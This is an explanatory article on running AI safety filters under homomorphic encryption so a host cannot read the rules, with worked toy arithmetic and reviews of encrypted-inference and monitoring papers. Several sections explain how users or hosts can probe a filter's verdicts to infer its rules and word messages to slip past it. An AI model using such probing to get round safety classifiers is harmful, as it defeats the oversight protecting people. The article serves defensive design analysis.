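# Confidential AI safety filters under homomorphic encryption: what stays hidden from the host and what queries reveal

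## A secret safety filter on somebody else's computer

A safety filter is a classifier or set of rules that allows or blocks messages to and from an AI system. Companies run these filters alongside their language models because a model trained to refuse harmful requests will still sometimes answer them. Homomorphic encryption is a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it. A confidential safety filter combines the two. An organisation encrypts its filter and gives it to a company it does not fully trust, and the company runs the filter on its own machines but cannot read the rules.

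A safety filter's rules can take the form of trained weights or a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes both. Traditionally, developers label thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content according to a written policy, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The finished classifier's decisions depend only on its weights. The newer method gives a reasoning model the written policy along with the content at run time, so developers can change its decisions by editing the policy. To hide a written policy, the host would have to run the whole reasoning model (20 billion parameters in the smaller of OpenAI's two versions) on encrypted text, whereas a small trained classifier is just a list of numbers to encrypt.

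The nearest real case involves the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude, then gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. In tests on a few hundred synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. By 21 August 2025, Anthropic had begun running it on a limited amount of Claude traffic, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The project used no encryption. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, and whatever it could not share presumably stayed out of the filter.

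Now suppose the agency wants to use the indicators it had to leave out. It builds the complete filter itself, encrypts it and sends it to the company, which applies it to conversations it can already read. A filter's owner may want to keep the rules secret because they contain sensitive knowledge, or because people who have read them can more easily word their messages to avoid detection.

This arrangement has four roles. The agency is the rule owner, which made the filter and wants to keep its rules secret. The company is the host, whose machines run the filter. The user types to the language model and may be an ordinary customer or an adversary. The key holder is whoever can decrypt the filter's result.

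The key holder is easy to overlook because an unencrypted filter doesn't have one. With plain homomorphic encryption, the host gets a verdict, allow or block, that it cannot read or act on. The key holder has to decrypt it quickly, while the user waits. Hosts also use verdicts for more than blocking. Anthropic found that its nuclear classifier had flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, and that a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. A host that cannot read verdicts cannot make that kind of correction. One party can also hold several roles. For example, the company can become a user of the filter by typing test conversations into it.

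### A filter with three weights

A filter small enough to check by hand computes three numbers from each conversation and blocks when

3a + 2b − c − 4 > 0.

The features could be anything measurable. For example, a could be the number of mentions of restricted materials, b the number of requests for quantities or procedures, and c the number of signs that the user is doing coursework. The score is 3a + 2b − c − 4, and the filter blocks the conversation if the score is above zero. The rules are the weights 3, 2 and −1 and the threshold 4. A conversation with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 scores 1, so the filter blocks it. With one sign of coursework, the same conversation scores 0, so the filter allows it.

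This is a linear filter, one that blocks when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a paper on safety monitoring, calls linear classifiers a popular choice for detecting harmful text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a production-grade filter whose first stage is a linear probe. The probe takes the activations that the language model already computes while processing text, multiplies them by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability. The probability rises with the sum, so a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the sum. The real probe differs from the toy in two ways that matter for secrecy. It has far more than three inputs, and the exchanges it flags go to a second stage that needs more computation, so users do not see the probe's verdicts directly.

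### Inspecting the computation and watching the answers

Someone could try to learn the numbers 3, 2, −1 and 4 by inspecting the computation or by studying the filter's verdicts. The host owns the machine, so it can copy the memory, log every intermediate value and keep the files for years. Anyone who sees the verdicts can study those instead. If the filter blocks a conversation with c = 0 but allows the same conversation with c = 1, a user learns, without decrypting anything, that c counts in the user's favour.

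What the host can learn by inspecting the computation is a separate question from what anyone can learn from the answers, and solving one problem may not help with the other. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), the model's weights stay on the server, but the client sees the intermediate values at every nonlinear step. Those values divide the network into shallow pieces, each of which the client can reconstruct by regression that takes little compute. The paper therefore claims no confidentiality for the model and warns that keeping the weights on the server will not stop a determined client from extracting them. *Cerium* (2025), a system for encrypted inference on several graphics processors, puts model stealing out of scope because the client receives the model's outputs. Encryption does not prevent a client from learning about the model in either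 of these ways, and neither paper measures how much the outputs reveal in practice.

### Fully homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute on ciphertexts, the encrypted forms of messages, and obtain an encrypted result without the key. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that this might be possible. Craig Gentry presented the first scheme in 2009 in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*.

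An ordinary encryption scheme consists of three algorithms. KeyGen produces the keys, Encrypt turns a message m into a ciphertext c, and Decrypt uses the secret key sk to turn c back into m. FHE adds a fourth, Evaluate. As Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, Evaluate takes the public key, a function f and ciphertexts of the messages m₁, …, mₖ, and returns a new ciphertext c* such that

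Decrypt(sk, c*) = f(m₁, …, mₖ).

The equation alone is too weak a requirement, because Evaluate could satisfy it by returning f and the unchanged ciphertexts, leaving Decrypt to decrypt them and compute f. Gentry (2010), in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, therefore also requires that the result be no larger than a fresh ciphertext and no slower to decrypt, however complicated f is.

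In a confidential filter, the messages are the rules, and f is the procedure "apply these rules to this conversation". Gentry briefly mentions the idea as a way for a customer to search files in the cloud while hiding the search.

Van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2009), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, published a scheme that needs only whole-number arithmetic. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, pick a small random number r and a large random number q, and compute

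c = m + 2r + pq.

To decrypt, divide c by p and take the remainder nearest to zero. An even remainder means that m is 0, an odd one that m is 1. The remainder is m + 2r, which cryptographers call the noise, and decryption works as long as the noise lies between −p/2 and p/2. With p = 1001, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Ciphertext | As noise plus a multiple of 1001 | Noise | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|
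| 5012 | 7 + 5 × 1001 | 7 | 1 |
| 7012 | 5 + 7 × 1001 | 5 | 1 |
| 5012 + 7012 = 12,024 | 12 + 12 × 1001 | 12 | 0 |
| 5012 × 7012 = 35,144,144 | 35 + 35,109 × 1001 | 35 | 1 |

The sum decrypts to 0 because the scheme adds bits modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The product decrypts to 1 because 1 × 1 = 1. Multiplication gives the logical AND of two bits, 1 − x gives NOT, and 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) gives OR. Any computation on a fixed number of bits can be built from these operations. Nobody needs the number 1001 to do the adding and multiplying.

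The noise protects the key. Without it, the two ciphertexts would be 5005 and 7007, and Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor would give the key, 1001. With noise, the ciphertexts are 5012 and 7012, and the same method gives 4, which is useless to an attacker. Anyone could still find a key as small as 1001 by trying every candidate. Gentry's suggested sizes grow with a security parameter λ, with λ² bits for the key and λ⁵ bits for q. Setting λ to 100 would mean a key of 10,000 bits and about ten billion bits of ciphertext for every bit of message. Practical systems use more compact schemes, in which noise plays a similar part.

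Randomness also explains why 5012 and 7012 look unrelated although they encrypt the same bit. This is required for semantic security, which means that no efficient attacker who sees an encryption of one of two messages can identify the message noticeably better than by guessing. The host therefore cannot tell whether two encrypted weights are equal, or whether an encrypted verdict is allow or block, but it can still see how much computing it does. *Cerium*'s guarantee does not cover the size and structure of the computation. Similarly, the company in the nuclear example might learn that a filter has three weights, but none of their values.

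### Why noise forces bootstrapping

Adding two ciphertexts adds their noise, and multiplying them multiplies it. With p = 1001, decryption is reliable only while the noise stays below about 500. A host could add 71 copies of 5012 and stay under that limit, with noise of 497. Multiplication reaches the limit much sooner. Squaring the product in the last row of the table gives noise of 35 × 35 = 1225, which is over the limit. The remainder nearest to zero is now 224, which is even, so the ciphertext decrypts to 0 when the right answer is 1. A larger key allows more operations before decryption fails, but a long enough computation will exceed the limit for any fixed key.

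Bootstrapping removes the limit. The key holder encrypts the secret key under a second key and gives the host the result. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the host encrypts it again under the second key and uses Evaluate to run the decryption procedure on the doubly encrypted data. This removes the inner layer of encryption, so the host now has the same bit encrypted under only the second key, and the only noise left is what the decryption procedure added. Gentry compares this to a jeweller whose workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes, with gloves that stiffen after a minute. When the gloves stiffen, the worker puts the box inside a new one that already contains the first box's key, unlocks it there and continues working.

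The trick works only if the scheme can run its own decryption procedure, plus one more operation, before the noise grows too large. The integer scheme can't quite do this, because its decryption involves dividing one very long number by another. The fix is to publish a disguised hint about 1/p that lets the host do part of the division beforehand.

In a linear filter, the weighted sum is easier to compute than the comparison with zero, because the sum needs only one layer of multiplications followed by additions. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system that filters encrypted prompts, uses CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate real numbers that has no "greater than" operation. The system replaces the comparison with three polynomials of degrees 15, 27 and 29, applied one after another. Their multiplications use up the room for noise, and restoring it through bootstrapping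 takes a lot of computation.

### Keys that open only part of a message

FHE leaves the verdict locked until the key holder decrypts it. Two other kinds of encryption give out more limited keys.

In attribute-based encryption (ABE), a key opens a ciphertext only if stated attributes satisfy a policy. Boneh, Sahai and Waters (2012), in *Functional Encryption*, give the example of a company message that only accounting or sales staff with an office in the main building can open. In ciphertext-policy ABE, the sender attaches the policy to the message, and each employee's key carries that employee's attributes. Key-policy ABE puts the attributes on the message and the policy in the key. A secure scheme must also prevent two employees from pooling their keys to open something that neither could open alone. In ordinary ABE the policy is public, so the encryption protects the message but does not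 hide a filter's rules. A filter can still use ABE as a component, because it can let a host open exactly one of two sealed values, one standing for allow and the other for block.

Functional encryption is more general. An authority with a master key issues a special key for a function f, and whoever holds that key can compute f(x) from an encryption of x but learns nothing else about x. In one example from Boneh and colleagues, the recipient of encrypted mail gives the mail server a key for a function that returns 1 for spam and 0 for everything else, so the server can filter spam without reading the mail. The mail is encrypted in this example, whereas a confidential safety filter needs the filter to be encrypted and the conversation to be readable. An earlier, more formal paper with the same main title, also by Boneh, Sahai and Waters, describes this possibility for encrypted programs,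 where a key can reveal the program's output on a specific input and nothing else about it.

Here, "nothing else" means precisely that whatever an attacker with keys for f₁, f₂ and so on can work out from the encryption of x, some other efficient algorithm could work out from the values f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, without the ciphertext. The definition assumes the attacker learns those values, and it doesn't limit how much a large collection of them can reveal about x. If x is a filter and the values are its verdicts, the definition therefore leaves open how much those verdicts reveal about the filter.

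### Semi-honest and malicious parties

Cryptographic guarantees depend on how the parties are assumed to behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies everything it sees, while a malicious party may deviate from the protocol. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2025) assume that both sides are semi-honest in *FHEON*, a toolkit for running image classifiers under encryption, and say most earlier work does the same. In the nuclear example, a semi-honest company would run the agency's filter faithfully and keep a copy of every ciphertext. A malicious company could skip the filter and let every conversation through. FHE by itself does not prevent this, because it keeps data confidential but does not prove that the host did the right computation.

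Probing means submitting chosen inputs and observing the answers to learn the rules. It fits these categories badly, because a user who sends a thousand slightly different conversations and notes which ones get through has followed every step of the protocol. Min and colleagues call their client malicious in its choice of input but assume that it otherwise follows the encryption protocol correctly, which makes it semi-honest by the definition above. A proof of security against semi-honest users therefore gives a rule owner no assurance against probing, and the owner should check which sense of "malicious" a paper uses.

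### The model is usually not the secret

Most research on encrypted inference (running a trained model under encryption) protects the user's input from a server that can read the model. Njungle and colleagues describe a server with plaintext weights as typical of machine learning sold as a service, where the provider owns the model. *EI-DDLGN* (2026), a system for encrypted classification, does not consider model confidentiality and assumes that the server knows the architecture and every function the model has learned. With the confidential filter, the company may read the conversation, but the model has to stay hidden from the machine running it.

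*HE-Guardrail* runs a safety filter under encryption, but it protects the user's prompt rather than the filter's rules. The user encrypts a prompt and keeps the key. The server runs the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a safety filter on the encrypted prompt. The filter produces an encrypted number g, which is close to 1 for a safe prompt and close to 0 for a harmful one. The server then returns g times the model's answer plus (1 − g) times a stock refusal, with some added noise, and the user decrypts the result to get either the answer or the refusal. The encrypted filters reached the same decisions as their unencrypted versions in 99.7% of cases. This is good evidence that a filter can work under encryption, but little evidence that its rules can be hidden from the server, which owns the filters and calibrates them in plaintext.

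| Arrangement | Rule owner | Host | Key holder | Hidden from the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear classifier of 2025 | NNSA for the indicators, Anthropic for the classifier | Anthropic | None | Nothing |
| *HE-Guardrail* | The server's operator | The server's operator | The user | Prompt, response and verdict |
| Confidential filter under FHE | The agency | The company | The agency, or a party it chooses | Rules and verdict |

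Systems that encrypt the model are rarer. Njungle and colleagues say their toolkit could be extended to encrypted weights, but they do not pursue this. *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for several parties to jointly adapt a classifier, keeps the classifier's final layer encrypted while the server applies it to queries.

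## The case that encryption hides the rules

A semi-honest host that holds encrypted weights but no decryption key learns nothing about their values, however long it studies the computation, provided it never finds out the filter's verdicts. This is the strongest claim that encryption supports, and it follows from semantic security.

Suppose the agency in the nuclear example sends the company encryptions of zeros instead of its real weights and threshold. The company performs the same operations on ciphertexts of the same size. If its results looked noticeably different, the company could tell encryptions of the real numbers from encryptions of zeros, which semantic security rules out. So anything the company can work out from the real ciphertexts, it could also have worked out from encrypted zeros, which contain no information about the rules. Min and colleagues rely on the same guarantee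 to keep prompts secret from their server, and it holds whether a ciphertext contains a prompt or a weight.

The guarantee also holds against anyone who steals the files from the company, such as a dishonest employee or a hacker. This may be the main appeal for an agency worried about leaks of its weapons indicators.

This argument holds only if the company doesn't see the verdicts. A filter made of zeros never blocks anything, so a company that saw the verdicts would soon notice the swap. Semantic security doesn't limit what else the company could learn from them.

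### Running the three-weight filter

The integer scheme of van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues encrypts single bits. Replacing the 2 in its formula with 20 lets it encrypt small whole numbers:

c = m + 20r + pq.

To decrypt, find the noise as before, then divide it by 20 and again take the remainder nearest to zero. With p = 1001 as before, the agency encrypts its three weights and the constant −4 like this:

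| Number | How the agency encrypts it | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 + 20 × 1 + 5 × 1001 | 5028 |
| 2 | 2 + 20 × 2 + 8 × 1001 | 8050 |
| −1 | −1 + 20 × 1 + 3 × 1001 | 3022 |
| −4 | −4 + 20 × 2 + 6 × 1001 | 6042 |

The company receives only the ciphertexts. For a conversation with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, it computes

1 × 5028 + 1 × 8050 + 0 × 3022 + 6042 = 19,120

and sends the result to the agency, which is the key holder here. The agency divides by 1001 and gets a remainder of 101, then divides 101 by 20 and gets a remainder of 1. The score is 1, which is above zero, so the agency's answer is to block. If the conversation also contains one sign of coursework, the company adds 3022 and sends 22,142. The remainders are now 120 and 0, so the answer is to allow. These are the same scores that the unencrypted filter gave.

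### Encrypting the conversation as well

The company could read this conversation, so it multiplied each encrypted weight by a number it knew, and the noise in the whole sum was only 101. If the user encrypts the conversation too, the company has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which also multiplies their noise. Suppose the user encrypts a = 1 and b = 1 with noise of 21 each. Multiplying the encrypted a by the encrypted 3 gives noise of 23 × 21 = 483, just under the limit of about 500, and the product correctly decrypts to 3. Multiplying the encrypted b by the encrypted 2 gives noise of 42 × 21 = 882, which is over the limit, so the product decrypts to 1 instead of 2.

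Encrypting both sides also complicates the choice of keys. In the schemes described so far, the company can combine ciphertexts only if they use the same key, so whoever can decrypt the result can also decrypt the weights if the company passes on the encrypted weights.

Most systems therefore encrypt either the model's weights or the queries, but not both. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists these as the two common arrangements. The choice depends on whether the model's owner is willing to show the model to the server.

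### Why the threshold is harder than the sum

CKKS cannot compare numbers because its additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials. Polynomials change smoothly, so they can only approximate a threshold, which jumps from allow to block at a single point. The three polynomials in *HE-Guardrail* approximate the jump closely, but their combined degree is 15 × 27 × 29 = 11,745. Each multiplication can at most double the degree, so the server needs at least 14 multiplications in a row, compared with one for the weighted sum.

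The imitation is also never exact. When *HE-Guardrail* blocks a prompt, the encrypted number g should be 0 but might come out as 0.01. The system represents each word of its answer as a list with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. Min and colleagues show that the user would then decrypt a list with 0.99 in the position of the refusal's word and 0.01 in the position of the word the filter was meant to suppress. A user could read the whole forbidden answer from these small values, so the server adds enough random noise to hide them.

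In their paper on *HE-MAN*, a toolset for running neural networks on encrypted data, Nocker, Drexel and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of polynomial matters. Their networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so has to distinguish positive from negative, as a threshold does. They took a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy and replaced its ReLU functions with polynomials. With a straight line, accuracy fell to 9.7%, about the same as guessing. A polynomial of degree 7 gave 98.5% when fitted to the full range of values seen in sample data, but only 15.1% when fitted to a slightly narrower range. Such polynomials quickly reach huge values outside the range they were fitted to.

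Nocker and colleagues also tried a different encryption scheme, which can compute any function of one number with a table lookup during bootstrapping. On encrypted digits, this version reached 98.4% accuracy but took 1672 seconds per image. The polynomial version, for which they chose degree 3 to save time, reached 78.9% and took 236 seconds.

The simplest solution is to let the key holder do the comparison, as the agency did above. The key holder then sees scores as well as verdicts. This reveals nothing new if the key holder wrote the rules, but a key holder who didn't write them learns more about them from scores than from verdicts.

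### Encrypted models in HE-MAN and PRICE

*HE-MAN* only sketches the arrangement that a confidential filter needs, in one paragraph about a cloud server that receives the model in encrypted form. Nocker and colleagues expect this setup to run more slowly but give no measurements. They don't specify who would hold the key. In the system they built, the client holds it, and a client with the key could decrypt the model if it obtained the cloud's copy.

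The timings above come from a system in which the model's owner runs the unencrypted model on its own machine and the client sends encrypted inputs. The encryption protects the client's data. The client never sees the weights, but that would also be true of an ordinary online service without encryption. The encryption settings even reveal a little about the model, because the owner has to choose settings that suit it. In the polynomial version, the client can learn from them the maximum number of multiplications in a row.

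*PRICE* (Nguyen, Manh and colleagues, 2026), a system for classifying photographs, comes closer to a practical linear filter. A phone sends a photo to a trusted machine, such as a hospital's own gateway, which runs most of the neural network unencrypted and reduces the photo to 512 or 768 numbers. The trusted machine encrypts these numbers and sends them to an untrusted cloud server, which computes one weighted sum for each possible class and returns the encrypted scores. The trusted machine decrypts the scores and picks the highest, so the server doesn't have to compare encrypted numbers.

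The algorithms from Nguyen and colleagues encrypt only the photo's features. The cloud server gets the classifier's weights in plaintext, so the cloud operator could read the classifier. The paper nevertheless describes the server as running an "encrypted final-layer classifier", which sounds as if the rules are hidden.

The results are still useful because, in a weighted sum, multiplying encrypted features by known weights takes the same kind of operation as multiplying encrypted weights by known features. With nine or ten classes, the cloud's part took about 18 milliseconds and the whole process about 57. With 1000 classes, they took 74 and 185 milliseconds. Accuracy was identical with and without encryption on all five sets of images.

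One of *PRICE*'s ciphertexts is about 263 kilobytes and can hold 4096 numbers, so it could store all the weights of a linear filter with up to 4096 features. A filter that gives each conversation one score should therefore run on encrypted weights in tens of milliseconds, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test this. The estimate excludes the time spent communicating with the key holder and covers only linear filters, such as the first stage of Anthropic's production-grade filter.

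### Secret rules as automata

A single weighted sum does not capture rules that depend on the order of events or on how long something lasts. *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for such rules. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a formal language for statements about sequences, such as "the glucose level always stays above 70". A safety rule states that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

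Their system turns each rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one to another as it reads its input. For example, a rule that blocks a conversation at the third request for quantities needs an automaton with four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more requests so far. The automaton reads one bit per message, which is 1 if the message contains such a request.

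When the bits are encrypted, the server cannot tell which state the automaton is in. But it can use an operation called CMux, which takes an encrypted bit and two other ciphertexts. CMux returns an encryption of what the first ciphertext contains if the bit is 1, or what the second contains if it is 0, and the server doesn't learn which it got. An earlier method uses CMux to work backwards from the last message. If there were two requests before that message, the verdict is block if the last bit is 1 and allow if it is 0, so the server uses CMux to select between them. It does the same for every other state, then moves back one message and repeats the process. After it processes the first message, the result for the starting state is the encrypted verdict.

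This method has to wait for the last message before it can begin. Banno and colleagues give two ways to process messages as they arrive:

- **Reverse** first builds a new automaton that gives the same verdicts when it reads the messages in reverse order. Running the backwards method on the reversed automaton uses up the messages from first to last, and gives a verdict after each bit. The counting rule needs no extra states when reversed, but in the worst case the number of states grows exponentially.
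- **Block** keeps the original automaton and cuts the input into short blocks. For each state the automaton could be in at the start of a block, the server works out the encrypted state at the end. It then uses its encrypted record of the actual state to select the right result. Before it can use that record, it has to convert it to another type of ciphertext, which takes almost a thousand times as long as one CMux.

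Banno and colleagues tested both on simulated blood-glucose readings from people with type 1 diabetes, taken once a minute and encoded in nine bits each. The server was a workstation with 32 processor cores. These are four of the six rules, with the average time per reading:

| Rule | States | States when reversed | Reverse | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always between 71 and 179 | 21 | 20 | 2.2 ms | 173 ms |
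| If below 64, back to at least 64 within 25 minutes | 237 | 237 | 4.2 ms | 206 ms |
| At least 70 from minute 100 to minute 700 | 10,524 | 2,712,974 | 22.2 s | 184 ms |
| At most 350 from minute 100 to minute 700 | 11,126 | 2,885,376 | 23.6 s | 182 ms |

Reverse is much faster for small rules, taking 2 to 5 milliseconds. The last two rules have to keep track of the time, which requires thousands of states, and reversing them produces millions. For one further rule, the computer ran out of memory while building the reversed automaton. Block took between 49 and 207 milliseconds on all six rules, because it considers only the states the automaton could have reached by that point, at most 27 here. Both methods kept up with one reading a minute whenever they ran. A chat filter has to respond faster, but Block's fifth of a second might be acceptable if something else had already reduced each message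 to a few bits.

The roles are the reverse of those in the nuclear example. The server's operator wrote the rule and runs it unencrypted. The client encrypts the readings, holds the key and receives the verdicts. The system hides the readings from the server and the rule from the client. Swapping which one is encrypted would change the computation, which is not the case with a weighted sum. To hide the rule from its host, the owner would have to encrypt the automaton, and the server would have to look up an encrypted state in an encrypted table at every step. Banno and colleagues did not try this.

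They do assume a malicious client. One danger is that such a client could find clues to the server's rule in the noise of a result. In the three-weight example, the agency saw the remainder 101 before reducing it to the score of 1, and that remainder depended on exactly which ciphertexts the company had added. The server therefore randomises each result before returning it. The proof that this works requires an additional security assumption about the encryption scheme.

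The verdicts can also reveal the rules. Under the first rule in the table, a client that submits slowly falling readings gets an alert at 70 and so learns the lower limit. Banno and colleagues correctly point out that no finite number of verdicts can uniquely identify an automaton of unknown size, but this is weak protection for a rule owner, because a client can learn a limit without being certain about the rest of the automaton.

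Later monitoring systems also hide the rule from the party being monitored. In a protocol from *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (2025), the monitor learns only whether the system obeys the rule, and the system never learns the rule. In *Sharing The Secret* (2026), Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues split the monitored data among several computers so that no single computer can read it. This is orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption, but every monitoring computer knows the rule.

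| System | Rule owner | Host | Key holder | Rules hidden from the host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HE-MAN*, as tested | Model owner | Model owner | Client | No |
| *HE-MAN*, untested cloud version | Model owner | Cloud server | Not specified | Yes |
| *PRICE* | Operator of the trusted machine | Cloud server | Trusted machine | No |
| Banno and colleagues | Server | Server | Client | No, the host wrote them |

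The argument for hiding rules from a host is therefore sound in theory, but none of the three systems was tested with this arrangement. Their timings suggest it would be practical for small filters.

### The claim about probing

*Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar, 2025) goes further and claims that encryption also protects rules from people who test them. It studies networks of connected devices that keep a shared ledger. Each device has attributes, such as a role, a security clearance and a trust score, and an access policy uses these to decide whether to process the device's requests. This is attribute-based access control, which, unlike attribute-based encryption, involves no encryption of its own. The paper adds FHE to evaluate an encrypted policy on a device's encrypted attributes, and only "authorized policy enforcement points" can decrypt the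 decision.

They conclude that this design "prevents adversaries from inferring the decision boundary through repeated probing". This is partly right, because an attacker who breaks into a machine in the middle of the process sees only ciphertexts and cannot tell which attribute led to a refusal or how close the device came to being accepted.

Probing doesn't require any of that information. The enforcement point decrypts the decision to act on it, and the device then finds out whether its request was accepted. Suppose the policy requires a minimum trust score. If the network accepts a device's request when its score is 0.46 and refuses the same request when its score is 0.44, anyone who knows those scores has located the minimum to within 0.02. Encrypting every intermediate value doesn't prevent this. The claim would hold only if the attacker could not find out the decisions, which is hard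 to arrange when the attacker is the one requesting access.

The experiments don't test the claim either. Padia and colleagues simulated a network of 16 devices, about five of them malicious, and ran three learning-based defences against five families of attack:

- In the naive attack, malicious devices damage the trust scores of others at random.
- In the collusive attack, they raise each other's scores and lower those of honest devices.
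- In the adaptive attack, they switch among five ways of manipulating trust, favouring whichever has worked best so far.
- In the Byzantine attack, they send conflicting messages to different devices and operate under several false identities.
- In the time-delayed attack, they behave well for 25 rounds of training and then turn on the others.

All five attacks target the trust scores or the agreement between devices. None sends varied requests to find out what the access policy allows. The adaptive attack comes closest because it learns from experience, but it learns only which kind of manipulation works.

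Padia and colleagues nevertheless list the encrypted policy among their defences against the adaptive attack. They report using it in all 15 simulated combinations of defence and attack, so they had no unencrypted version for comparison. They measured how well each defence identified malicious devices using the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. Against the adaptive attack, the two defences based on neural networks scored 1.00 and the simplest one scored 0.50. All three used the same encryption, so encryption cannot explain the difference. They write that their experiments "focused on learning agent performance".

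Other work on encrypted inference is more cautious. Nocker and colleagues put model extraction outside the scope of *HE-MAN*. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* treats extraction as a separate problem that needs an extra mechanism, such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness to limit what answers reveal.

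## The case that answers reveal the rules whatever is encrypted

If the company can see the filter's verdicts, it can learn about the agency's rules by submitting test queries, without decrypting anything. Cryptographers don't consider this a failure of the encryption, because their standard definition of security excludes whatever a party can work out from its own inputs and outputs.

### Security as simulation

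The argument about encrypted zeros in the previous section is a simulation proof. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains simulation as a comparison between the real world and an ideal world that is secure by definition. For encryption, the attacker in the ideal world receives no ciphertext. If an attacker who has the ciphertext can learn no more about the message than the attacker without it, the ciphertext reveals nothing. The comparison also works when attackers already know something about the message, for example that it is in English.

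When two parties compute something together, at least one of them should get an output, so the ideal world has to include that output. In the nuclear example, the ideal world has a trusted go-between who collects the conversation from the company and the rules from the agency, and tells the company only the verdict. A protocol is secure if the company learns no more from it than it would from the go-between.

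For semi-honest parties and a function without randomness, the formal version requires an efficient algorithm S₁, the simulator, such that for all x and y

S₁(1ⁿ, x, f₁(x, y)) ≈ view₁(x, y, n).

With the company as party 1, the symbols mean the following:

- x is the company's input, the conversation, and y is the agency's input, the rules.
- f₁(x, y) is the output that the company should get, the verdict.
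- view₁(x, y, n) is everything the company has in front of it during the protocol: its input, its random numbers and every message it receives, including the ciphertexts.
- n is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys. The simulator receives it as 1ⁿ, a string of n ones, which is a technical way of letting its running time grow with n.
- ≈ means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage, one that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other polynomial in n.

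A matching condition covers the agency, and another requires the outputs to be correct.

The simulator gets the verdict but not the rules. If it can still produce a convincing imitation of everything the company sees, the company could have produced that imitation itself from the conversation and the verdict, so it learned nothing more from the protocol. Under plain FHE the company gets no verdict, so f₁ is empty and the simulator can encrypt zeros. If the company gets the verdict, the simulator encrypts zeros and adds the true verdict at the end.

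Two verdicts from the three-weight filter are enough to show that signs of coursework count in the user's favour. The simulator receives the same two verdicts, so anyone could draw the same conclusion from the simulator's imitation, and the protocol has therefore leaked nothing under the definition. The condition applies to every conversation x, including those the company wrote to learn the rules.

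A protocol can satisfy the security definition and still reveal all the rules. If f₁(x, y) = y, the company's proper output is the rules themselves. The agency can then send them in plaintext, and the protocol is perfectly secure, because the simulator also receives the rules and only has to copy them. The definition doesn't determine whether an output is safe to reveal, so someone has to decide that before choosing f.

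Recent proofs follow this pattern. *FBAN* (2026), a system that recognises users by their behaviour, gives its simulator a list of "unavoidable service leakage" for each check, which includes the decision to accept or reject the user. The proof then replaces the user's encrypted behaviour with encrypted zeros. *Pacifo* (2026), a system for running a neural network under encryption, replaces the network's parameters in the same way, which is the step a confidential filter needs. Neither proof limits what someone could infer from a long series of decisions.

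### A program that nobody can read

Program obfuscation would do more for a rule owner than FHE. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can make sense of its code. With an obfuscated filter, the company could read the verdicts without waiting for a key holder to decrypt them.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper first presented in 2001, define the ideal version of this, which they call a virtual black box. Whatever anyone can efficiently compute from the obfuscated code, they could also have computed by submitting inputs and reading the answers. The obfuscated program O(C) must compute the same function as the original program C and be at most polynomially larger. In addition, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every C,

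|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

A(O(C)) is the attacker's answer, after studying the code, to some yes-or-no question such as "Does coursework count in the user's favour?" S^C is a simulator that can query C but cannot see its code. |C| is the size of the program and α is a negligible function. In words, an attacker with the code reaches any given conclusion about as often as one who can only query the program.

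The definition therefore takes query access as given, so even a perfect obfuscator would let the company probe the filter. The company could also run its own copy as often as it liked, without anyone counting the queries. Function privacy, which hides the function inside a functional-encryption key, has a similar limit because whoever uses the key still sees the function's outputs.

Barak and colleagues prove that no efficient obfuscator can achieve even this for every program. Their proof starts with two long random strings, u and v, and two programs. Program C outputs v on input u and zeros on any other input. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on u, and outputs 1 if the result is v and 0 otherwise.

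Someone who can only query the two programs will almost certainly never find u, or a program that answers u with v, so C looks to them just like a program that always outputs zeros. Someone who has the code can give C to D as input. Even if C is obfuscated, it still answers u with v, so D outputs 1. If C had been the program that always outputs zeros, D would almost certainly have output 0. The attacker can therefore tell which program C is without understanding its code, which someone limited to queries could almost certainly not do.

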